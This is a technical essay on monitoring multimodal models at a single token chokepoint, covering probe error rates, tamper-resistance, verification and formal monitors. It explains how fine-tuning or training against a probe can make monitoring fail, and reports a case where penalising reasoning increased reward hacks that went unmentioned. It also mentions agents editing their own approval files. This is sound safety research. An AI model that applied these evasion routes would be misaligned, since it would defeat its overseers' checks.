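The last-token detector on Gemma had no false alarms on harmless images, but the test included fewer than 1,000 such images. The true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless images.

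Published precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can also mislead, because it depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small classifier on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B, a text model. On one collection of prompts, it caught 98.5% of harmful requests with a precision of 99.7%. If half of those prompts were harmful, the false-alarm rate was about 0.3%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be about 3% if only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful.

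A probe that takes little compute could still select images for a slower check. If the second check had the same error rates as the hypothetical probe and made independent errors, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Zhang and colleagues tried this arrangement with their image probe and second pass. For SmolVLM2 on MSSBench, requiring both to raise an alarm lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 0.0%, but also lowered the share of harmful cases caught from 40.3% to 16.9%.

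### Drawing what a state represents

A reviewer who receives an alarm can see the original picture but not what information the model extracted from it. For models that generate images, *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a way to make the model draw what a text token's vector represents.

Their method, V-LENS, takes the vector at a chosen token and layer, and substitutes it for the word "thing" as the model processes the request "a photo of a thing". Vectors differ in average and spread from layer to layer, so the method first adjusts for this:

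$$v = \mu_R + s_R \frac{D(h - \mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h - \mu_\ell) \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average vectors at the layer $h$ comes from and the layer $v$ goes into. $D$ rescales each number to the spread at the second layer, and $s_R$ sets a typical distance from the average. The model then draws a picture with its own image generator, without extra training.

In one example, the models are asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on. They answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the vector at "animal" produces a picture of one. Braun and colleagues also tested 20 words with two meanings, such as "seal", by using each word twice in a sentence. In the four models that generate images by gradually removing noise, both meanings appeared in the pictures for 12.5 to 15 of the 20 words, averaged over two word orders. When two descriptions of unnamed objects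 ended in the same word, the pictures showed both objects for only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs.

A model may contain the right information even when the drawing fails. Three of the models often correctly identified what "it" referred to, although V-LENS drew the right object for both sentences of a test pair only 2–11% of the time. After training with pictures of the right objects, the rate rose to 86–94%, with no significant loss in general image generation or text knowledge. An operator might be able to train a model to make its internal states easier to inspect.

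Braun and colleagues tested text tokens, and nobody appears to have tried the method at [EOI]. In Chameleon and Emu3, image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so an [EOI] vector might not work in place of a word. The adjustment would at least need averages computed from [EOI] vectors instead of from ordinary text. If the method worked, an auditor could treat a drawing of a weapon as a reason to investigate, but a drawing of a garden wouldn't be enough to clear the image.

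## Tamper-resistance: who can change the chokepoint or what it shows?

Anyone who relies on a probe's score, or on a drawing of an internal state, has to trust the vector behind it. Premise 4 requires that the people whose content the monitor checks can't alter the check, the chokepoint or that vector. A probe at [EOI] computes

$$s = w \cdot F_\theta(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $F_\theta(x)$ is the [EOI] vector at the chosen layer. The operator sets $w$, $b$ and the threshold, and can guard them like any other data. But the user supplies $x$, and whoever trains the model sets $\theta$.

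### Protecting the code

The software that copies the vector, computes the score and acts on it can run in a process that users can't access. This is easy if the model only answers questions, but takes more care if the model is an agent that can run commands on the same machine.

Li and colleagues found that developers of coding agents don't always take this care. With permission checks switched off, all three agents they tested could edit their own settings files. One of them, Codex CLI, uses a second model to approve or refuse actions, and that model's verdict goes into a file the agent can write to.

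Li and colleagues tested two of the monitors with five kinds of failed reply, including empty messages, dropped connections and a 100-second silence, and both monitors blocked the action every time. A monitor at [EOI] should do the same and withhold the model's reply if the probe crashes or the vector doesn't arrive.

These precautions meet Anderson's requirement for $w$, $b$ and the code, but they don't protect $F_\theta(x)$, which the model computes from an image someone else chose.

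### A user who chooses the image

With the weights fixed, the [EOI] vector depends only on the image and any text before it. In Chameleon, the tokenizer limits the user's control somewhat by reducing a 512 × 512 picture from about 6.3 million bits to 13,312. A change to the pixels that leaves every code the same has no effect at [EOI]. But there are still $2^{13{,}312}$ possible sequences of codes, so the user has many ways to influence the vector.

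Serra and colleagues warn that a narrow gate may make a model vulnerable, because small changes to one token could strongly alter the output. Their patching experiment shows that the output depends on the [EOI] token, but not how far a user can control that token. They replaced the whole [EOI] vector with one from a picture of a different animal, rather than making a small change, and they did this inside the model, where a user of a hosted service has no access. They didn't measure the smallest change that would strongly alter the output, or alter a picture to produce a particular vector.

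People can evade monitors that read a model's internal states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They present probes as a supplement to other measures, including some at the user level.

### Someone who fine-tunes the model

Changing a model's weights affects every later request, while a user's image affects only one. Serra and colleagues showed that a little training is enough to make a model stop depending on its gate.

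They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half from a set of visual instructions and half from VQAv2, and hid [EOI] from the text positions throughout. Each model went through the data once in batches of 128, which makes about 117 updates. The team used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to them. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the corrected matrix is

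$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Serra and colleagues used $r = 128$ and $\alpha = 256$. The correction to a matrix of this size then has about 1.05 million adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$ itself.

During training, they measured performance on 2,000 test examples from MS-COCO and VQAv2, both with [EOI] visible and with it blocked. They also ran an ordinary fine-tuning in which the text could attend to everything:

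| Stage | Score with [EOI] visible | Score with [EOI] blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Normal | Much lower, especially for captions |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | About the same | Still much lower |
| After fine-tuning with [EOI] hidden | About the same | Close to normal |

Serra and colleagues present the masked training as a way to make models more robust. If a model depends on one token, damage to that token ruins its answers. Spreading the information over many tokens removes this weakness, but it also leaves no single token to monitor. A developer might reasonably apply this training to make a model more reliable without knowing that another team has put a filter at [EOI].

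The experiment doesn't show what a probe would find at [EOI] afterwards. The model might become like Janus, where a probe at [EOI] could still raise correct alarms for ordinary pictures but blanking the token would change little.

The training also takes little compute. Serra and colleagues ran all their Chameleon-7B and Emu3 experiments on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. A customer who only uploads examples to a hosted fine-tuning service normally couldn't hide a token, so this route is mainly open to people who have the weights and control the training code.

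Ordinary fine-tuning seems less of a threat, since the gate survived it in both models. Emu3 had also been fine-tuned on 187,500 ordinary examples before Serra and colleagues tested it for a gate, and it still had one. But these runs used general questions, instructions and captions. Fine-tuning a model to read invoices or medical scans might teach it to attend more to individual image tokens, and nobody seems to have tested this.

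Even if the gate survives, fine-tuning can move the vectors and throw off the probe's threshold. Suppose that scores for harmless images average 0, those for harmful images average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 1.64, and an update then shifts every score by the same amount:

| Shift in scores | Harmful images caught | False alarms |
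|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 5% |
| Up by 1 | 99% | 26% |
| Down by 1 | 64% | 0.4% |

A downward shift is harder to notice than an upward one, which would soon bring complaints. After a downward shift the monitor raises fewer alarms, and an operator could easily think the traffic has improved.

A built-in bottleneck is safer in one respect. Changing the model's weights can't reopen the direct links, because the software closes them with an attention mask. But fine-tuning can still change how the compression token represents an image, so a probe trained on the old representation may stop working.

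### Training that rewards a quiet monitor

A developer can also weaken a monitor by including its score in the training objective. Suppose the probe at [EOI] raises too many alarms, and the developer adds a penalty for high scores:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda s$$

Here $L$ is the quantity that training reduces, $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures errors in the model's answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training can lower $s$ by making the model take in less forbidden content or by making it represent the same content in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The same drop in $s$ reduces the penalty by the same amount either way, but if the training questions are about that content, changing its form has the advantage of keeping the answers accurate.

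A filter can create the same pressure without an explicit penalty. If it runs while the model learns by trial and error, and a refused request earns no reward, training favours whatever does not trigger the filter.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on an image chokepoint, but Google has described a similar case with written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers read these steps for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

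| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about 10%.

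In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The analogy with [EOI] is imperfect because a model can learn during training to take fewer shortcuts, but it cannot control which pictures users send. We also don't know whether an internal vector would change as easily as written text. Still, in both cases the penalty applies to the signal and not directly to what the developer cares about.

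A light penalty may still be worthwhile. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the training doesn't optimise against it too strongly.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why stronger optimisation is a problem. Suppose a task earns $R_c$ if the agent follows the safety rules and $R_v$ if it breaks them, and a monitor catches violations with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $P$. Breaking the rules earns more on average when

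$$R_v - qP > R_c$$

If an agent earns a reward of 10 for breaking the rules and 6 for following them, and loses 20 when caught, a monitor that catches half of all violations makes following the rules the better choice, because a violation then earns 0 on average. If the agent learns to get caught only 10% of the time, a violation earns 8 on average, and training favours it. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

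Keeping the monitor's output out of training removes this pressure, but that may become harder as developers rely more on internal signals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes monitors of internal states more urgent. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A developer with a reliable probe for this signal would obviously be tempted to train against it.

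### Fixed weights and repeated tests

Operators can prevent many of these changes by fixing the weights. Each time the model loads, they can check the weight file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, against a stored value. Li and colleagues recommend similar checks, with signatures and pinned versions, for the extensions that agents load.

The hash has to cover more than the main weights. Developers often store a LoRA correction in a separate small file and add it when the model loads. The original file would then still match its hash after the training that Serra and colleagues describe. The hash also has to cover the probe, the threshold, the attention mask and the code that builds the prompt. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the system is the one the operator tested, and a user's image might still mislead the probe.

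Every deliberate update changes the hash, so the operator has to test the chokepoint again. Standard accuracy tests aren't enough, because the masked fine-tuning left ordinary scores about the same. For Chameleon-7B, a useful set of tests would be:

| Test | Result before the update | Sign of trouble afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO captions with [EOI] blocked | 0.04 | A higher score, which means another route now works |
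| MS-COCO captions with image tokens blocked | 0.27 | A lower score, which means the gate supports less by itself |
| Swapping animals at [EOI] | Answer changes in about 90% of cases | Fewer changes |
| Probe on new labelled images | The operator's own error rates | More misses or more false alarms |

The normal caption score is 0.48, so if the score with [EOI] blocked rose to 0.40 after an update, the operator would know that blanking the token no longer works as a filter.

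### Reading several places

An operator can also monitor more than one token. If an update moves content from [EOI] to the image tokens, a monitor that reads both is more likely to detect it.

Kramár and colleagues designed probes of this kind for Google's Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design, MultiMax, examines every position in the prompt and keeps the highest score on each of several learned measures:

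$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the vector at position $j$ after a small network has processed it, and $v_h$ is one of $H$ learned vectors. Taking the maximum keeps a long prompt from diluting the score of a short harmful passage. If one position out of 1,000 scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005 but the maximum is 5.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that reads the prompt itself. A very low probe score clears the request, a very high one flags it, and the language model decides the rest. When the language model decided about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone. They also report a combination that did better than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

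Because the language model reads the original prompt, changes to Gemini's internal vectors don't affect its classification. But it never receives the requests that the probe clears. If an update lowered the probe's scores, more harmful requests would pass without the language model checking them. Sending it a random sample of cleared requests would reveal this and take little extra compute.

### Probes in production

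Google runs probes in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues' results informed that deployment. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the probes as quite a complex change because they touch many parts of the company's infrastructure. Even if a probe is small, an operator has to protect every part of the system that carries its input or output.

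Lindsey writes that Anthropic is also starting to base production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These reports show that reading internal states is practical at scale, but they are weaker evidence about tamper-resistance. Google and Anthropic control their own weights, so they have little reason to worry about outsiders fine-tuning the model that a probe reads. An operator who downloads an open model can freeze their own copy but not the copies other people run. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes were fragile when real inputs differed from the training data, for example in length, which makes it harder to tell tampering from an ordinary change in traffic.

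### The case for a monitor outside the model

Li and colleagues argue that a reference monitor for an AI agent must lie outside the model. They audited eleven kinds of defence. Four work through the model's input, including some that train the model to prioritise certain instructions or to separate instructions from data. All four failed the test of tamper-resistance, because untrusted text reaches the same model and can override the rule. The seven that work outside the model, such as programs that intercept an agent's tool calls, all passed.

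Suppose an agent reads a web page that includes a picture of an instruction to delete the user's files. A filter at [EOI] has to recognise the instruction in a vector, whereas a program outside the model can refuse any command that deletes files in a protected folder. The program works the same way whether the instruction travelled through [EOI] or the image tokens, and whether or not someone has fine-tuned the model.

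Li and colleagues think the program must be outside the model and must also cover every way of deleting a file. A probe at [EOI] is only partly outside the model it is meant to guard, because its evidence comes from that model.

For images, an operator could make monitoring more independent of the main model by running a separate classifier on the original picture. The user could still choose a picture that misleads the classifier, but fine-tuning the main model or training it to avoid alarms wouldn't change the classifier's output. The operator would have to pay for a second network and would lose what a probe can reveal about the information the main model extracted from the picture.

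The strongest outside checks work on actions, because a program can compare a file path or web address with a list. A program can't check a rule about what a model may say about a photograph that exactly, so the outside monitor has to be a classifier too. Being outside the model protects this classifier from changes to the model, but it can still make mistakes.

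## Verifiability: can anyone show that the check works?

Someone has to show that the check works, whether it is a classifier outside the model or a probe inside it. Premise 5 requires analysis and tests that cover every case the system may meet, and Anderson thought this possible only for a small mechanism. A probe at [EOI] looks ideal for this, because its 4,097 parameters would fit on about ten printed pages.

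### What the operator has to trust

The trusted part of a system is everything that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold. It clearly includes the probe and the code that acts on its score. But the score also depends on the probe's input vector. In Chameleon-7B, the [EOI] vector at layer 12 depends on the image tokenizer and the first 12 of 32 layers, which contain about 2.6 billion parameters if all layers are the same size. Do those parameters belong to the trusted part?

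A reference monitor does not rely on the program it checks being trustworthy. A bounds register works even if a huge and hostile program computes the address, because the hardware uses the same number it checked. A built-in bottleneck comes close to this. In Fwd2Bot, the second pass receives only the summary, so a program that checks the summary checks exactly what the second pass will use.

The other answer is that they do, because a vector has no fixed meaning. Address 45,000 refers to the same place in memory whichever program uses it, but a residual-stream vector represents a weapon only because of how the trained weights produce and use it. With different weights, the same 4,096 numbers could mean something else.

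How much must be verified depends on what the operator claims. If the claim is only that the software withholds a reply whenever the score reaches the threshold, only the probe and its code need to be verified. If the claim is that the filter blocks pictures of weapons, the model's weights need to be verified too. The mechanism is then far too large to meet Anderson's requirement, since even GCOS III, with at most 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet it.

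### Proof, samples and undefined terms

An operator can prove some claims about a chokepoint and test others on samples. A few claims can't be proved because nobody has stated them exactly yet.

The behaviour of a linear probe is easy to prove. Take a box of vectors with centre $c$, in which each number $i$ may differ from the centre by up to $r_i$. The lowest score in the box is

$$s_{\min} = w \cdot c + b - \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

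For example, with two numbers, let $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$, $c = (3, 1)$ and $r = (0.5, 0.5)$. The score at the centre is 5, and the lowest score in the box is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the threshold is 3, the probe acts on all of the infinitely many vectors in the box. The formula also works for 4,096 numbers, but it doesn't show which images produce vectors in the box.

| Claim | Best support | What remains open |
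|---|---|---|
| Text positions can't attend to image tokens | Proof from the attention mask | Whether the software applies the mask in every layer |
| The loaded weights are the ones the operator tested | Cryptographic hash | Whether those weights were any good |
| The probe acts on every vector in a given region | Proof from the formula above | Which images lead to that region |
| The probe catches 95% of harmful images | Labelled sample | Images unlike the sample |
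| Closing the bypass costs Chameleon-7B 0.21 of its caption score | Knockout on a sample | Other prompts, and what the model normally uses, since patching can disagree with knockouts |
| A vector in this region means "harmful" | None | An exact definition of "harmful" |

The last claim differs from the others because a proof needs a statement of the form "for every image in the set $H$, the score is at least $\kappa$", and nobody can write down the set $H$ of harmful images. An operator can ask reviewers to label a few thousand pictures and measure how often the probe agrees with them. This is useful, but it only shows how well the probe matches those reviewers on those pictures.

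### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a probe catches all of 3,000 harmful images in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ tests without a miss, it is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 3{,}000$ this is about 0.1%. Here are the bounds for some other results:

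| Harmful images tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

A miss rate of 0.1% might be good enough for ordinary traffic. If one image in 10,000 is harmful, the probe would miss about one harmful image for every ten million images it checks.

However, the test images have to be independent and resemble the traffic. If the 3,000 images are ten crops each of 300 photographs, the operator may learn little more from them than from 300 images. A representative sample is also hard to collect, because an operator would have to label about 30 million ordinary images to find 3,000 harmful ones. In practice, people build test sets from known collections, so the bound applies to images like those in the collections.

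The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker searches for images that the probe misses. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker sending random harmful images would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one past the probe. A deliberate search could take far fewer. Doda's probes, for example, missed far more harmful requests when the requests were inside a jailbreak prompt.

Testing with skilled attackers helps, but Anderson identified its limits in 1972. The Air Force used "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into its systems. Anderson thought their value questionable because the results depended heavily on the team's quality and experience. A successful attack revealed a flaw, but fixing it gave no assurance that the team had found them all. If a team failed, which none was known to have done at the time, the only conclusion was that "the security state of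 the system is unknown".

For certification, Anderson wanted a proof that an abstract model of the system was secure, followed by a demonstration that the real system matched the model. The operator of a filter at [EOI] would need a proof about the network itself.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove what some networks do for every input in a region. They usually prove robustness, which means that small changes to an image $x$ never change its class:

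$$\text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 1/255$, each colour value may move by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Closeness to a known picture of a cheetah replaces a definition of "cheetah".

The leading tools compute bounds on what each neuron can output, and split the problem into pieces when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network takes an input between 0 and 1. Two neurons both output the input unchanged, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. We want to prove that the output stays below 0.6. A crude method that bounds each neuron separately allows one to be 1 while the other is 0, so its bound on the output is 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.5 in each half, and the proof succeeds. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits,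 since each one can double the number of pieces.

An annual competition shows what sizes the tools can handle. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven entered the next one, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. These are the results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, on three of the tests:

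| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | 30 | 418 properties proved, 662 refuted |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 properties proved |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 properties proved |

VGGNet-16 is large, but it is a convolutional network, and its operations are much simpler than attention. The vision transformers are closer to Chameleon, but their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each to make verification feasible. They take 32 × 32 pixel images and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The first 12 layers of Chameleon-7B have more than 30,000 times as many parameters. Some larger networks in the competition also include transformer components, but they take only four or five numbers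 as input.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the test results don't show that these proofs are correct. The test's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and the organisers count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The sentence classifier is the closest match for a probe at [EOI], because it is about the same size and reads vectors that a much larger language model computes from sentences. Its designers took each sentence of one class, generated variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around the variants' vectors. The tools had to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two of them settled all 1,080 cases within 20 seconds per case. In 61% of the cases, the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere in the box.

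Those failures may not correspond to real sentences, because a box can contain vectors that no sentence produces. The proofs cover only the box, and a new paraphrase might have a vector outside it, since nobody verified the language model that computes the vectors. Ladner and colleagues report the designers' suggestion that verified classifiers could serve as filters for larger systems. A filter of this kind for images would have the same limits, because its proofs would cover vectors rather than pictures.

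An operator could avoid the gap by verifying a small classifier that reads the pixels directly, but training a classifier to be robust makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to two steps. With a version trained for changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs cover only small changes to the test pictures, and an attacker can send an entirely different picture.

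The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that another program can check.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

A proof could be shorter if researchers knew how the network computes its answer. Suppose they found that the probe's score depends on ten features of a picture, each with four possible values. They could then check $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations instead of $2^{13{,}312}$ sequences of image codes. But the proof would also need a limit on how much everything else could change the score. Knockouts and patching can't establish that limit, because they measure effects only on the images tested.

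Such a proof would therefore need a nearly complete account of the relevant mechanism, and two of the largest teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This makes sense for teams that need working monitors soon, but it makes a near-term proof about a model of Chameleon's size less likely.

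### A monitor with a verified policy

Engineers have had more success with proofs about rules for an agent's actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. From these it infers a list of simple actions, such as "read this file" or "upload that one". If the policy permits every action, the monitor makes the command's changes permanent; otherwise it discards them.

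The policy uses labels that follow the data. In one example, an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label to "Sensitive".

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, for any starting labels and any number of actions. One property is that an agent that starts without secret data never takes any in. To see the core of the proof, order the labels as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and let $T$ be the highest label of anything the agent has read. Reading a file with label $\sigma$ changes $T$ to

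$$T' = \max(T, \sigma)$$

The policy permits a read only if $\sigma \le \text{Sensitive}$. If $T \le \text{Sensitive}$ before the read, then $T' \le \text{Sensitive}$ after it. The same rule covers data from the network, and no other action raises $T$. Every step therefore preserves $T \le \text{Sensitive}$. The team used a language model to write its proofs, but Lean checks each proof step, so nobody has to trust the model.

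The proof starts from the inferred actions, so if the monitor overlooks a copy, the report keeps its old label and the upload goes through, even though every theorem remains true. Sistla and colleagues therefore include the inference step in the trusted part of the system, along with the operating system's kernel, the recording software and Lean itself.

They checked the inference by testing. A program generated chains of file operations with known effects, carried them out in many different ways, and compared the monitor's conclusions with those effects. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. Early versions of the monitor missed some things, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. By Anderson's standard, the 0% result leaves the security of the inference step unknown.

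On two collections of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. If the 344 were an independent sample, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 0.9%. But the team had refined the policy using runs from these collections, so the bound is probably too low. A language model given the same policy in writing caught 89.2% of the attacks.

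The scope excludes attacks that depend on what content means, such as a malicious change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can catch these. They suggest adding a trusted classifier, but the guarantees would then hold only if the classifier is right. A filter at [EOI] would depend on such a classifier for every verdict. Tether's inference step at least has a definite right answer, since a process either read a file or didn't. An operator could test a probe similarly on computer-generated scenes with known contents, but would still lack a definition of "harmful" to test against.

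For agents, an operator can sometimes avoid having to recognise content. One of the seven properties is that an agent that has read anything labelled "Untrusted" can't gain administrator rights. If the operator gives that label to every picture from the web, the rule holds whatever the picture shows and whichever tokens carry its content. But the agent also can't gain those rights after reading a harmless picture.

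### Production monitors without proofs

Companies already use monitors of internal states without proofs of this kind. Lindsey writes that evaluating, improving and deploying such monitors has become more urgent. A tool from Anthropic shows why evaluating them is hard. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions.

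The two language models could in principle develop a private code in which "garden" stands for a weapon, and the reconstruction would still be accurate. But the descriptions became more informative during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to confirm findings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which is good evidence that the tool is useful for investigations. Using it as a filter would add to what has to be trusted, because both language models start as copies of the model under study. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that adds about 14 billion parameters.

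OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system with probes at the bottom, followed by a model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of its own traffic and red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are so new that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.
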